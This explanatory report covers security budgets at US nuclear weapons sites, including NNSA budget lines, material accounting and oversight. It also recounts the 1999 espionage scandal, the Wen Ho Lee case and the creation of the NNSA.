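# Safeguards and Security Budgets at US Nuclear Weapons Laboratories

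## What the weapons laboratories protect and who pays for it

The United States splits responsibility for its nuclear weapons between two departments. The Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since 2025, develops and operates the missiles, aircraft and submarines. The Department of Energy (DOE) designs, builds and maintains the warheads they carry. Within DOE, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is responsible for this work. Congress created NNSA as a semi-autonomous agency in 2000, partly because of concern about security at the weapons sites.

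The government owns these sites, but companies and university-led groups run them under contract. Their workforce is about 60,000, most of it at the eight laboratories, plants and test sites named in the Department of Energy (DOE)'s *National Nuclear Security Administration Overview FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. Together the sites make up the weapons complex. DOE calls the work of protecting them safeguards and security, which covers guarding the sites, keeping count of nuclear material, protecting classified information and vetting people. Most of the money comes through one budget line, Defense Nuclear Security, which totals a little over $1.2 billion in 2026.

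### The eight sites

Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore have historically designed the nuclear part of every US warhead: a plutonium core surrounded by explosives, a second stage that may contain uranium and lithium, and the case that holds them. Sandia, the third laboratory, designs the parts that arm, fuze and fire the weapon, and fits it to the missile or aircraft. The other five sites make parts, assemble or dismantle warheads, or run experiments. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2024) lists each site's work and operator.

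| Site | What it does and holds | Operator, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Warhead designs (B61, W76, W88); makes plutonium pits, the cores of warheads | Triad: Battelle, Texas A&M, University of California |
| Lawrence Livermore, California | Warhead designs (W80, W87, B83); supercomputing and fusion experiments | Bechtel, University of California and partners |
| Sandia, New Mexico and California | Designs for non-nuclear parts; radiation-hardened electronics | Honeywell subsidiary |
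| Y-12, Tennessee | Makes uranium parts; stores highly enriched uranium | Consolidated Nuclear Security: Bechtel, Leidos and partners |
| Pantex, Texas | Assembles and dismantles warheads; stores pits | PanTeXas Deterrence, from autumn 2024 |
| Kansas City, Missouri | Makes and buys non-nuclear parts | Honeywell |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Processes tritium, a short-lived material that modern warheads need; pit plant in preparation | Fluor, Honeywell, Huntington Ingalls |
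| Nevada National Security Site | Experiments with plutonium and high explosives that stop short of a nuclear explosion | Honeywell, Jacobs, Huntington Ingalls |

These sites need different kinds of protection. Kansas City makes no nuclear parts, but a foreign engineer could learn a good deal about a warhead from its drawings and components. According to the Congressional Research Service, the NNSA uses contract guard forces to protect weapons-usable material at four sites: Los Alamos, Nevada, Pantex and Y-12. Livermore and Sandia are not on that list, though both hold weapon designs.

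### Material, information, people and buildings

Warheads and their materials are the obvious things to protect. The military holds most of the stockpile, but the NNSA stores and secures undeployed warheads and dismantles retired ones, as the Congressional Research Service notes. NNSA sites also hold special nuclear material, the legal term for plutonium and certain enriched or fissile uranium.

The Department of Energy (DOE) sorts special nuclear material into four categories by type, quantity and "attractiveness", meaning how readily someone could turn it into a weapon. Category I needs the strictest protection and Category IV the least. The system dates from at least 1988, when *DOE 5632.2A* tied physical protection to the four categories. Another early DOE order made the Category IV rules the minimum and called for controls in keeping with the material's economic and strategic value.

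Civilian rules for nuclear material in storage during international transport, which FindLaw reproduces, show how protection requirements increase from Category III to Category II. Category III material needs an area with controlled access. Category II material needs constant surveillance by guards or electronic devices, inside a physical barrier with few entry points. DOE has separate rules for weapons sites, but they follow the same principle.

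Several Category III lots in one building might add up to a Category II or Category I quantity. DOE calls this accumulation roll-up. If a thief could plausibly gather the lots and steal them, the site has to plan for the higher category.

The laboratories also protect classified information, which comes under two bodies of law. Most government secrets are national security information, which officials classify under a presidential order. Nuclear secrets are Restricted Data, which the Atomic Energy Act defines as information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material, or the use of that material to produce energy. The NNSA also keeps the two on separate computer networks. One secret-level network handles national security information and connects to the military's system, while another, the Enterprise Secure Network, carries Restricted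 Data between the sites. The Department of Energy's *Protection of Use Control Vulnerabilities and Designs* (2026) sets stricter access and handling rules for Sigma 14 and Sigma 15, two classes of data about the features that prevent unauthorized use of a weapon.

Security also covers more than 60,000 personnel and 6,000 buildings, according to the Department of Energy's *Weapons Activities FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. For these, sabotage is a greater concern than theft. Some sites hold chemical, radiological or biological material that could harm people outside the fence, and some buildings would be very hard to replace. The NNSA is keeping Building 9212 at Y-12 running to ensure a supply of enriched uranium until its successor opens. The successor costs $10.35 billion and isn't due until January 2032, so an attacker who wrecked the old building before then could seriously damage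 the weapons program.

### Why a copied file is a different problem from missing metal

Each DOE facility tracks its nuclear material by dividing itself into material balance areas, zones with fixed boundaries and their own accounts. The books for each area start from the last count, add what came in and subtract what went out. Staff then measure what is physically there. If the books show 50 kilograms of plutonium and the measurement shows 48.5, someone has to explain the 1.5-kilogram difference.

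Every measurement carries some error, and a plant that dissolves, casts and machines metal leaves traces of it in pipes and filters. If the combined error on that 50-kilogram balance were two kilograms, the 1.5-kilogram gap could be either measurement error or missing metal. The Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), the current order, therefore requires measurements with uncertainties small enough to detect theft. A thief might also leave something similar in the container, so sites have to consider such "substitution material" when they plan an inventory. An inventory finds a theft only after it has happened, so sites need monitors at the exits and surveillance of the storage areas to catch one in progress.

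Even a perfect inventory of documents and disks would not reveal that someone had copied a file, because the original stays in place, unchanged. Access logs may reveal the copying if the system records it and somebody checks them. Otherwise, the first sign may come years later from a defector, an intercepted message or a foreign weapon.

DOE's incident rules treat the loss of information and its compromise as separate events. A site can discover that a disk is missing and never learn whether anyone read it. Information can also be compromised while every disk is in its place. Recovering stolen plutonium ends the danger from that plutonium, but after recovering a stolen file, nobody can be sure whether other copies remain.

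Nearly all the protection for information has to come before a theft, by limiting who can see a secret and where copies can go. But someone who copies a weapon design still needs plutonium or enriched uranium to build the bomb. That is probably one reason guards and barriers take a much larger share of the security budget than information security does.

### Who writes the rules, who follows them and who checks

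The Secretary of Energy is responsible for the whole program, and the deputy secretary approves its policies. The NNSA's chief of defense nuclear security directs it at the weapons sites. The 2026 order, dated August 5, replaced eight older ones, including the rules on material accounting. It is part of a wider effort, once called Project Velocity, to lighten procedures at DOE sites, which revised or cancelled about 58 directives in its first phase, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Rebranded DOE initiative meant to review operation at national labs* (2026).

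Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026) says that modernization does not mean a weaker commitment to standards. Whether that proves right will depend a good deal on the sites, because the new order leaves much of the detail to local plans, including how often a site counts its plutonium. Managers can put guards and money where the risk is, but outsiders will find it harder to tell whether two sites protect the same thing equally well.

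A DOE order binds management and operating contractors, which run government-owned sites for a fee, only once a DOE contracting officer writes its requirements into their contracts. Until then, the old requirements stay in force. The change can happen quickly. Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I Section J9* lists the new order as added on August 18, 2026, and several of its predecessors as removed the same day, although Fermilab is a physics laboratory outside the weapons complex.

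The contractor then writes a site security plan covering barriers, locks, alarms, badges, guard posts and inventories. At NNSA sites, the plan starts from the design basis threat, a classified description of the attackers a site must be able to defeat. Once a federal official reviews and approves the plan, it has the force of a DOE order. A contractor that breaks the rules on nuclear material or classified information may face a civil penalty. Contractors may analyze and report a weakness, but only a federal official may accept the risk of leaving it uncorrected.

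The most visible part of any plan is the protective force of armed, uniformed guards, who number more than 2,200 across the complex. Most work for contractors, though federal regulations give them limited powers of arrest and govern their use of force. Each site writes its own rules of engagement, including the conditions for deadly force, and a federal security official and government lawyers must approve them. A separate budget line funds the federal agents, roughly 300 according to the Congressional Research Service in 2024, who move warheads and nuclear material between sites by road.

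The contractors test and report on their own performance. Eight NNSA field offices, most of them on or near the sites, oversee the contractors, and DOE headquarters checks the security plans against the rules. In 2014 the department set up an Office of Enterprise Assessments to inspect sites independently of the offices that run them. DOE's inspector general and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, investigate particular problems.

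The NNSA's plan for 2027 provides for just 1,992 federal employees, about one for every 30 contractor workers, and only some of the federal staff deal with security. Relations with the contractors have been poor at times. In 2014 a panel appointed by Congress called the relationship "dysfunctional" and criticized oversight that rewarded delay and excessive caution. A National Academies study found some improvement by 2020.

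### From the budget request to the guard's wages

The federal fiscal year starts on October 1 and is named for the calendar year in which it ends, so fiscal year 2027 began on October 1, 2026. The budget process starts with the request, which is the amount the president asks Congress to provide. DOE supports the request with a long written justification for each program.

Congress then works on two bills. The National Defense Authorization Act sets policy and the amount the NNSA may receive, but the money comes from the Energy and Water Development appropriations act. The enacted amount is the figure that becomes law, and it can also be set by a different kind of act. For 2025, Congress passed a full-year continuing act in place of the usual appropriations bills.

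The figures can move a long way between these stages. Security money sits inside Weapons Activities, the NNSA account that also pays for the warheads themselves. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) followed that account as far as mid-July 2026:

| Weapons Activities | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Enacted, 2026 | 20.38 |
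| Request, 2027 | 27.44 |
| House authorization bill, 2027 | 27.59 |
| Senate authorization bill, 2027 | 27.02 |
| House appropriations bill, 2027 | 22.07 |

The House Appropriations Committee proposed about $5.5 billion less than the House authorization bill would allow and about $4.9 billion less than the Senate authorization bill would. Budget requests state what an agency wants, so enacted amounts are the better starting point for measuring what the country spends on nuclear security.

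After Congress enacts an amount, the NNSA has to obligate the money, meaning commit it legally, usually by adding it to a site's contract. The contractor can then spend it on costs such as guards' wages. Weapons Activities money does not expire at the end of the year, so balances can build up, and House appropriators cited $2.61 billion in unobligated funds when they explained their cuts. Extra money for weapons does not necessarily go to security. A 2025 law gave Weapons Activities $3.9 billion on top of its regular funding but gave Defense Nuclear Security nothing.

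Some of the cost falls outside that budget line. Cybersecurity has its own line, and the federal staff who oversee the contractors are paid from a separate account, which the House bill would hold at its 2026 level. DOE also charges a share of security costs to other agencies and firms that pay the sites to do work for them. It expects to collect about $53 million this way in 2027, half of it at Sandia.

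## The security budget by line and its share of weapons spending

Defense Nuclear Security received $1,084 million in fiscal year 2025 and $1,245 million in 2026, and the NNSA has asked for $1,306 million for 2027. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* divides the money into six operating lines. The 2025 budget also included a construction project at Y-12, meant to shrink the area the plant must guard most closely. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

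| Line | What it pays for | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protective forces | Armed guards, with their training, weapons, vehicles and buildings | 544.7 | 666.0 | 689.1 |
| Physical security systems | Barriers, alarms, access controls, explosive-detecting dogs, defenses against drones | 190.1 | 235.4 | 251.4 |
| Security program operations and planning | Site security plans, risk assessments, tests, incident reports, replies to auditors | 106.2 | 123.4 | 155.0 |
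| Personnel security | Clearances, badges, reliability checks, control of visitors | 63.6 | 76.8 | 83.0 |
| Nuclear material control and accountability | Measuring, recording and counting nuclear material | 53.4 | 63.8 | 65.0 |
| Information security | Classification guidance, searches for listening devices, control of classified documents | 72.1 | 80.0 | 62.3 |
| Construction at Y-12 | Smaller protected area | 54.0 | – | – |
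| Total | | 1,084.1 | 1,245.4 | 1,305.8 |

Guards account for 53% of the 2027 request and physical security systems for another 19%. Much of the equipment money goes to replacing systems that are wearing out. Some critical security systems are well past their design lives, and a refurbishment program covers barriers, sensors, cameras and lighting, giving priority to whatever is most likely to fail. At the sites that hold Category I material, the NNSA is also replacing Argus, an aging security system that Livermore manages centrally, with a newer system called Caerus.

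Guards and equipment together cost 15 times as much as the information security line, but that line excludes cybersecurity, which the NNSA funds separately. If the $450 million the NNSA is seeking for cybersecurity in 2027 is included, the ratio falls below two to one.

Information security is also the only one of the six lines that shrinks. The request cuts it by $17.8 million, or 22%, and the NNSA projects that it will stay below the 2026 level through 2031. None of DOE's stated reasons for the year's changes explains the cut. The request also adds $31.6 million to the planning line, so the NNSA may have moved some information security tasks there.

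### Why the budget is growing

The NNSA wants $60 million more for Defense Nuclear Security in 2027 than it received in 2026, an increase of 4.8%. Some of the increase would pay for higher labor rates for guards and other contractor staff, and some would pay for new work. Los Alamos is expanding its production of pits, Savannah River is preparing to make them, Kansas City is adding buildings, and Y-12 is getting ready to test its new uranium plant and move production there.

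Drones are another reason for the increase. The NNSA plans to update its existing counter-drone systems and buy new ones, and it tests candidates for later purchase on a range at Idaho National Laboratory. The request also covers work on Caerus and better shooting ranges for the guards. DOE does not give a dollar amount for each reason, so it's hard to say how much of the increase buys more protection and how much goes to higher wages for existing guards.

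The previous year's increase was much larger. Excluding construction, security funding rose by $215 million in 2026, or 21%. More than half of the increase went to Savannah River, where funding rose from $9.9 million to $131.1 million.

Construction of Savannah River's pit plant might account for part of the jump. But the NNSA's budget for operating facilities there nearly doubled in the same year, from $109 million to $210 million. That looks more like the NNSA taking over bills that another part of DOE used to pay. If so, much of the increase bought little extra protection. Without Savannah River, operating money for security rose by about 9% in 2026 and would rise by about 3% in 2027.

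### What each site receives

The budget also shows how much security money each site would get. The last column of this table gives that amount as a share of all the money the site would receive from Weapons Activities.

| Site | Security request, 2027 (millions of dollars) | Share of the site's Weapons Activities money |
|---|---|---|
| Y-12 | 227.6 | 9.3% |
| Pantex | 180.0 | 13.4% |
| Los Alamos | 160.7 | 2.7% |
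| Savannah River | 153.5 | 5.0% |
| Nevada | 147.8 | 12.2% |
| Livermore | 103.0 | 3.6% |
| Sandia | 98.1 | 2.8% |
| Kansas City | 52.2 | 2.5% |
| Headquarters and Albuquerque offices | 182.9 | – |

The three laboratories would receive a combined $362 million, which is 28% of the security line but just under 3% of the laboratories' own Weapons Activities money. Pantex's share is nearly five times Sandia's.

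These shares depend on each site's total budget as well as its security spending, so they don't rank how well the sites protect themselves. A site that holds weapons-usable material needs guards and barriers whatever the size of its research program. Los Alamos, which holds plutonium, has the third-largest security budget in the complex, but its share is low because the laboratory would receive $6.05 billion in all, much of it to make pits and build the facilities for them. In 2027 its security budget would rise by 3%, while its share would fall from 3.6% to 2.7%. Nevada would get almost as much for security from a total budget one-fifth the size.

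### Protecting weapons on the road

The Secure Transportation Asset budget line pays federal agents to move warheads and nuclear material by road in heavily modified trailers. According to the Department of Energy, the operation has not lost a cargo or had a radiological release since it began in 1974. Its budget is growing faster, in dollars, than the budget for the sites.

| Part of the transport budget | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2027 request |
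|---|---|---|---|
| New trailer, the Mobile Guardian Transporter | 103.6 | 130.5 | 195.8 |
| Vehicles, aircraft and agents' equipment | 59.7 | 71.0 | 148.3 |
| Agent training and new security technology | 23.9 | 34.0 | 35.4 |
| Buildings and communications | 40.1 | 55.0 | 54.4 |
| Program management | 8.9 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Federal staff and their expenses | 118.1 | 149.2 | 144.0 |
| Total | 354.2 | 448.8 | 587.1 |

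Two purchases account for nearly all of the $138 million increase in 2027. The NNSA wants $64 million to replace a Boeing 737 that is about 40 years old, and $65 million more than in 2026 for the new trailer. It expects to finish the first production trailer in fiscal year 2029 and then phase out the current model. DOE estimates the equipment cost of the whole trailer program at about $1.87 billion.

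The NNSA has struggled to hire and keep enough agents, and in 2026 it gave them a 10% pay supplement on top of a 3.8% raise for law enforcement officers. The staff budget would still fall in 2027 because the workforce is shifting toward junior employees on lower pay.

Counting the whole transport line as security somewhat overstates the cost of protection, because the government would have to move warheads even if nobody wanted to steal them. Leaving the line out would be worse, because ordinary trucking would not need armored tractors or armed federal agents.

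### Three measures of security's share

The simplest measure of security's share is Defense Nuclear Security divided by all of Weapons Activities. For 2027 that is $1,306 million out of $27,441 million, or 4.8%. A broader measure adds cybersecurity, and the broadest also adds secure transport.

The table lists 2026 twice, once without and once with the $3.9 billion that Weapons Activities got from the 2025 reconciliation law. Reconciliation lets the Senate pass tax and spending bills by a simple majority.

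| What counts as security | 2025 | 2026, regular money only | 2026, with reconciliation money | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Nuclear Security | 5.6% | 6.1% | 5.1% | 4.8% |
| Plus cybersecurity | 7.3% | 7.9% | 6.6% | 6.4% |
| Plus secure transport | 9.2% | 10.1% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

In regular appropriations alone, security's share of weapons spending rises in 2026 and falls sharply in 2027 by all three measures. The reconciliation money went to factories, maintenance, warheads and research, so including it raises the total but not security spending. With it included, the 2026 share drops from 6.1% to 5.1% by the narrowest measure, and the share no longer falls in 2027 by the broadest measure.

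DOE's tables leave the reconciliation money out of the comparison and show Weapons Activities growing by 35% in 2027. With that money included, the growth is 13%. The NNSA's administrator did include it when he told a House subcommittee that the agency's whole request was up 12% (Williams, 2026, *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams*).

Including this money seems fairer, since the NNSA planned to obligate most of it in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. Assigning all of it to that year is still an approximation, because the money is available through 2029 and the NNSA planned to leave up to $128 million of it until 2027 for the W80-5 warhead alone.

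The security share depends about as much on what is counted as on the year chosen. These figures include cybersecurity but exclude the $485 million that the NNSA has requested for information technology, because any large organization needs networks. But some of that money pays for classified networks, which exist because the work is secret. Adding all of it would raise the middle measure for 2027 from 6.4% to 8.2%.

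### Why the share can fall while spending rises

The NNSA requested $7.06 billion more in regular appropriations for Weapons Activities than it received in 2026. Less than 1% of the increase would go to Defense Nuclear Security. To keep its 2026 share of 6.1% of Weapons Activities, Defense Nuclear Security would need $1.677 billion, which is $371 million more than the NNSA requested for it.

The sites are not necessarily $371 million short. About half of the extra money is for modernizing production. The construction budget for the Savannah River pit plant alone would rise by $817 million, and the plant will have no plutonium to protect while it is unfinished. Nor does a site need twice as many guarded gates, fences and vaults when a warhead program's budget doubles.

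Security costs are more likely to rise when a new building starts to hold nuclear material, because the site may have to guard both the old and new buildings for a while. Y-12 is nearing that point with its new uranium plant.

A low share would be more worrying if it lasted after the new plants opened. The NNSA projects that Defense Nuclear Security will stay at 4.8% of Weapons Activities every year through 2031, but these projections are weak evidence of future spending. Each year's security total is exactly 2% higher than the last, and projected Weapons Activities spending grows at almost the same rate, which keeps the share constant. The security totals appear to come from a formula, since the needs of eight sites would be unlikely to grow so evenly.

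The projection still suggests that protective forces are the priority within the line. Their budget would grow from $689 million in 2027 to $770 million in 2031, an increase that accounts for three-quarters of all the added money. Physical security systems would grow by less than 3% over the same four years.

### What Congress has done with the request

The 4.8% share for 2027 also assumes that Congress grants the whole Weapons Activities request, which looks unlikely. If Congress approved the House appropriators' $22.07 billion instead and met the security request in full, Defense Nuclear Security would make up 5.9% of the smaller account, close to its share in 2026.

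The Senate's appropriators had not produced a competing bill by mid-July. In September, Myers (2026) reported in *Washington Waves* that Congress had extended government funding. Such stopgap laws usually hold agencies near the previous year's rate, which for Defense Nuclear Security would be about $1,245 million a year. The sites could keep paying their guards, but new equipment might have to wait.

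On November 12 the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published the text of its Energy and Water bill. Four days later it released the last five of its funding bills (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). By then the NNSA was more than six weeks into its fiscal year without a full-year budget.

Delays like this are common. The president signed the 2026 Energy and Water act on January 23, 2026, nearly four months after that fiscal year began, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026).

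### Comparing one year with another

Totals from different years do not always cover the same things. The 2025 total includes $54 million for the Y-12 construction project, so the total rose by 15% in 2026 while the money for running security rose by 21%. Savannah River's sudden growth would make the increase look too large if the NNSA took over costs that DOE had been paying elsewhere.

A 2% annual budget increase keeps pace with inflation only if prices rise by no more than 2% a year. The next table shows what the budget, excluding construction, would be worth in millions of 2027 dollars if prices rose by 3% every year. The 3% rate is illustrative, and guards' wages could rise faster or slower.

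| Fiscal year | Operating money for security | In 2027 dollars, at 3% inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, enacted | 1,030 | 1,093 |
| 2026, enacted | 1,245 | 1,283 |
| 2027, request | 1,306 | 1,306 |
| 2028, projection | 1,332 | 1,293 |
| 2029, projection | 1,359 | 1,281 |
| 2030, projection | 1,386 | 1,268 |
| 2031, projection | 1,413 | 1,256 |

Under that assumption, the budget would lose about 4% of its buying power between 2027 and 2031. The protective forces line would stay roughly level because it gets most of the increases. The other five lines together would lose about 7%, when Los Alamos and Savannah River expect to make more pits and Y-12 expects to have a new uranium plant to protect.

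The appropriation also leaves out what outside customers pay toward security, which came to about $49 million in 2025, or 4.5% of that year's appropriation. Sandia relies on these payments most. In 2027 they would make up more than a fifth of its combined security funding from customers and the appropriation. If those customers left, Sandia would have to find the money elsewhere or cut back, even if its appropriation stayed the same.

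Comparisons across several decades need even more care. DOE used to pay for site security out of overhead, the general charge that a site adds to the cost of its programs. When security got its own budget line, this existing spending became visible. Cybersecurity later moved to a separate line, which made the remaining security budget look smaller than it otherwise would have. A chart of the official totals would therefore show jumps and drops in years when security at the sites had not changed.

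### Security that other budgets pay for

Even the broadest measure leaves out some security spending. The six lines exclude counterintelligence, the work of finding and stopping foreign spies, and security at DOE sites outside the NNSA, such as the department's science laboratories. Some of these laboratories also do weapons work. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, for example, would receive $101 million from Weapons Activities in 2027, none of it from Defense Nuclear Security.

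The NNSA also tries to stop enemies from tampering with the weapons themselves. Its Nuclear Enterprise Assurance program looks for ways that someone could subvert a warhead or the equipment that the sites use to design, build and test it. The NNSA wants $121 million for the program in 2027, up from $75 million in 2025. DOE counts this as part of managing the stockpile. Counting it as security would add 0.4 percentage points to any of the three measures.

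New buildings are probably the largest omission, and the hardest to price. One reason for replacing Y-12's old uranium building is that it doesn't meet modern security standards. Thick walls and well-placed vaults can reduce the need for guards for decades, but they are paid for from the construction budget, along with the furnaces and plumbing. Their security cost would be hard to separate out because the same wall may serve both to contain uranium and to stop thieves.

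Some security construction is budgeted outside the Defense Nuclear Security line. The NNSA plans two buildings for the protective force at Los Alamos, one in 2030 and one in 2031, at $98.7 million each. DOE lists both under infrastructure, although it put the Y-12 project under Defense Nuclear Security. Three other future projects have the same $98.7 million price, so the amount is probably a placeholder. If it is about right, the two buildings would add roughly 7% to planned Defense Nuclear Security spending in each of those years.

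## How the espionage scandals of the 1990s created the NNSA

The NNSA and its separate security budget resulted from a spying scandal that became public in early 1999. China appeared to have obtained design secrets of the newest US warhead, and Los Alamos was the suspected source. By September Congress had passed a law creating the agency, which opened on March 1, 2000. Official inquiries found that security at the laboratories was poor but reached different conclusions about how much China had learned. Prosecutors never charged anyone with giving China the warhead secrets.

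### The search for the leak

In 1995 a "walk-in", someone who approaches an intelligence service uninvited, gave the CIA a secret Chinese document describing several US warheads. One was the W88, a compact warhead carried on Trident II submarine missiles. The FBI opened an investigation that September. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, a history of the affair last updated in 2006, the bureau reportedly had one or two agents on the case in 1996 and 40 by mid-1999.

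The investigators concentrated on one warhead, the W88, one laboratory and eventually one suspect. A panel of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1999), whose outside members review intelligence work for the president, thought this was too narrow. The document covered seven warheads, and key facts about the W88 had been available to many people in the military, DOE and private companies since at least 1983.

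Later evidence supported the panel. The Chinese document contained errors, and by November 1999 the FBI had reportedly traced them to one of the organizations that assembled the weapons, possibly Sandia, Lockheed Martin or the Navy. In October 2000 the investigation reportedly turned to the Pentagon and its contractors, after intelligence agencies concluded that China had obtained more missile secrets than warhead secrets. By then Congress had reorganized the weapons laboratories in response to the leak, though it may have come from elsewhere.

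### How much China learned

The boldest claims came from a House committee led by Christopher Cox, a California Republican. The House had set it up in June 1998 to study satellite exports, and the committee did not turn to the weapons laboratories until October. After two hearings on the warhead losses, its five Republicans and four Democrats unanimously approved a classified report on December 30. The Arms Control Association's *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective* describes the committee's record as much thinner on the laboratories than on the satellite companies.

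The public version came out on May 25, 1999. The committee reported that China had stolen classified information on seven warheads, including every type then deployed on US ballistic missiles, and had design information "on a par with our own". It recommended urgent work on counterintelligence at DOE, twice-yearly reports from the president on Chinese espionage and a full assessment of the damage.

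The committee's evidence included the walk-in's document and a series of Chinese nuclear tests between 1992 and 1996, which had already made US intelligence suspicious. But the committee also believed that Chinese intelligence had directed the walk-in. China may have wanted to show off its weapons or start a disruptive spy hunt in the United States, or it may have blundered. Whatever the motive, the document showed that China knew some secrets, but not how much its designers had used them.

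US intelligence agencies had finished their own damage assessment in April 1999, with help from experts at the three weapons laboratories. The agencies confirmed that China had obtained nuclear secrets by spying and judged that this had "probably accelerated" its weapons program by helping its designers avoid dead ends. But they didn't know whether China had any blueprints. China had also learned from published sources and its own research. It had not yet deployed a new nuclear weapon.

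The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board endorsed this assessment. Its panel rejected both the idea that China had learned very little and the idea that it had nearly copied the W88. The panel credited the Cox committee with drawing attention to real weaknesses, but complained that people in Washington had turned possible damage into "probable disaster".

Some outside experts were harsher. In *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), a critique published at Stanford University that December, the physicist Panofsky called the allegations of theft largely unsupported. Panofsky argued that if China did build better warheads, nobody could tell how much it owed to spying, published knowledge or its own designers. Danny Stillman, a former Los Alamos scientist who had taken part in exchanges with Chinese weapons scientists, thought China had made important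 advances on its own. Stillman relied partly on what those scientists said, and they had an obvious reason to deny theft.

Nicholas Rostow, who had been deputy staff director of the Cox committee, replied that its important findings rested almost entirely on classified evidence. This is a fair answer to critics who had seen only the public version, but it is less convincing as an answer to the intelligence agencies and the president's advisers, who had access to classified evidence and still reached a milder conclusion. There is a strong case that China stole secrets, but only a weak one that the theft brought its designs level with American ones.

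### What the Rudman panel found

President Clinton had asked for the advisory board's review on March 18, 1999. Warren Rudman, a former Republican senator, led the four-member panel, which had about 90 days to complete it. The members and their staff interviewed more than 100 witnesses, reviewed more than 700 documents and visited five sites. The panel published its findings in mid-June.

The fences, guards and alarms impressed reviewers. The sites were still well armed, even though budget cuts earlier in the decade had reduced guard numbers by 40% to 50%. An earlier audit had found more than four weapons for every armed officer at Los Alamos. But a spy could more easily apply for a pass and talk to staff than fight past the guards. Laboratories were giving clearances to people who didn't need them, losing track of classified documents and admitting foreign visitors without proper checks.

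Computer security was worse. In 1986, DOE inspectors warned that a user at one laboratory could move a classified file to the open part of the computer system without anyone noticing. Thirteen years later, even after Energy Secretary Bill Richardson shut down the laboratories' classified computers for weeks, an employee could still copy weapons secrets onto a tape and walk out with it. The panel doubted that money was the obstacle, since DOE already had an $18 billion annual budget.

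Rudman blamed a lack of accountability. Until early 1999, Sandia answered to nine DOE security organizations. When panel members asked senior DOE officials whom they reported to, the usual answer was "It depends". Energy secretaries stayed about two and a half years on average, so officials who disliked a reform could wait for the next secretary. They had even delayed carrying out a 1998 presidential directive on counterintelligence.

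The panel relied heavily on interviews with people it did not name, but its main complaints were old. Rudman told the House Armed Services Committee (1999) that over 20 years the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office) had produced 29 reports on these problems, DOE had written 61, and special panels had added more than a dozen.

The panel's preferred model was the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites. Its security chief sets the rules, and every manager has to carry them out. Contractors that fall short can lose part of their fee. To create a similar system at the laboratories, the panel proposed separating the weapons program from the rest of DOE. It added that reorganizing would almost certainly not be enough unless attitudes at the laboratories also changed.

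### The case against Wen Ho Lee

The FBI's only suspect was Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born American physicist who had worked for 20 years in the Los Alamos weapons design division. Lee wrote computer codes that simulate nuclear explosions. By January 1999 the FBI's Albuquerque field office doubted that he was the source of the W88 leak, partly because he had passed a polygraph test. Los Alamos still dismissed him on March 8, citing security violations.

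When investigators searched Lee's office, they also discovered that he had moved large weapons codes from the classified computer system to an open one and then copied them to portable tapes. On December 10, 1999, a grand jury indicted Lee on 59 counts of mishandling nuclear weapons information. Prosecutors said seven of the ten tapes were missing.

Prosecutors did not charge Lee with passing secrets to a foreign government. Some counts fell under the Espionage Act, which also covers improperly gathering or keeping defense information. Others, under the Atomic Energy Act, alleged an intent to harm the United States or help a foreign nation and carried a maximum sentence of life in prison. Lee said the tapes were backups. A judge denied bail, and the authorities held him in solitary confinement, shackled much of the time.

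The prosecution's case weakened over the following months. When Lee copied the files, they carried a provisional label, "Protect as Restricted Data", meant for large and changing sets of scientific data. The government raised their classification only after he lost his job. In August 2000 John Richter, a leading weapons designer, testified that 99% of the information was publicly available. An FBI agent admitted giving inaccurate testimony at the first bail hearing.

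On September 13, 2000, Lee pleaded guilty to one felony count of unlawfully keeping national defense information. The government dropped the other 58 counts, and Lee went free after 278 days in jail. Judge James Parker apologized for the unfair way the government had held Lee in custody. Parker blamed senior officials of the Energy and Justice departments, who he said had "embarrassed our entire nation and each of us who is a citizen of it".

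The US attorney, Norman Bay, answered that Lee had mishandled huge amounts of nuclear data and got caught. Lee had also copied some or all of the tapes, which he disclosed only two days before the plea. FBI agents later searched a landfill where Lee claimed to have thrown tapes away, but reportedly could not find them. The case reveals a serious lapse in computer security at Los Alamos but provides no evidence that Lee spied for China.

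Some of the failures would have cost almost nothing to prevent. The FBI did not search Lee's office computer because it believed it needed a warrant, but Lee had signed a waiver in April 1995 that let the laboratory monitor the computer. A counterintelligence official missed the waiver in the laboratory's records, and the FBI did not learn of it until May 1999.

### Why Congress chose a semi-autonomous agency

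Congress had four main designs to consider. *Improving Security at the Department of Energy's Weapons Labs* (Utt 1999), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, describes several of them and argues for a move to the Department of Defense.

| Design | Main backers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger security office within DOE | Richardson | Richardson set one up in 1999, but Congress wanted more |
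| A semi-autonomous agency within DOE | Senators Domenici, Kyl and Murkowski; Representative Thornberry; Rudman's panel, as one of two options | Became the NNSA |
| A fully independent agency, like NASA | Rudman's panel, as the other option | Not adopted |
| Transfer of the laboratories to the Department of Defense | Senator Grams and Representative Tiahrt, who also wanted to break up DOE | Not adopted |

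Since 1947 the government had kept weapons design in civilian hands, partly so that the people who certify a weapon as safe don't work for the people who would use it. Supporters of a transfer to the military pointed out that the military handles secrets every day, but Rudman's panel wanted to keep weapons design under civilian control.

Rudman said the panel's plan was meant to insulate the laboratories without isolating them. The new agency would be semi-autonomous, meaning that its head would report only to the energy secretary. It would have its own lawyers, personnel office, security chief and counterintelligence chief, and a separate budget so that other parts of DOE couldn't take its money.

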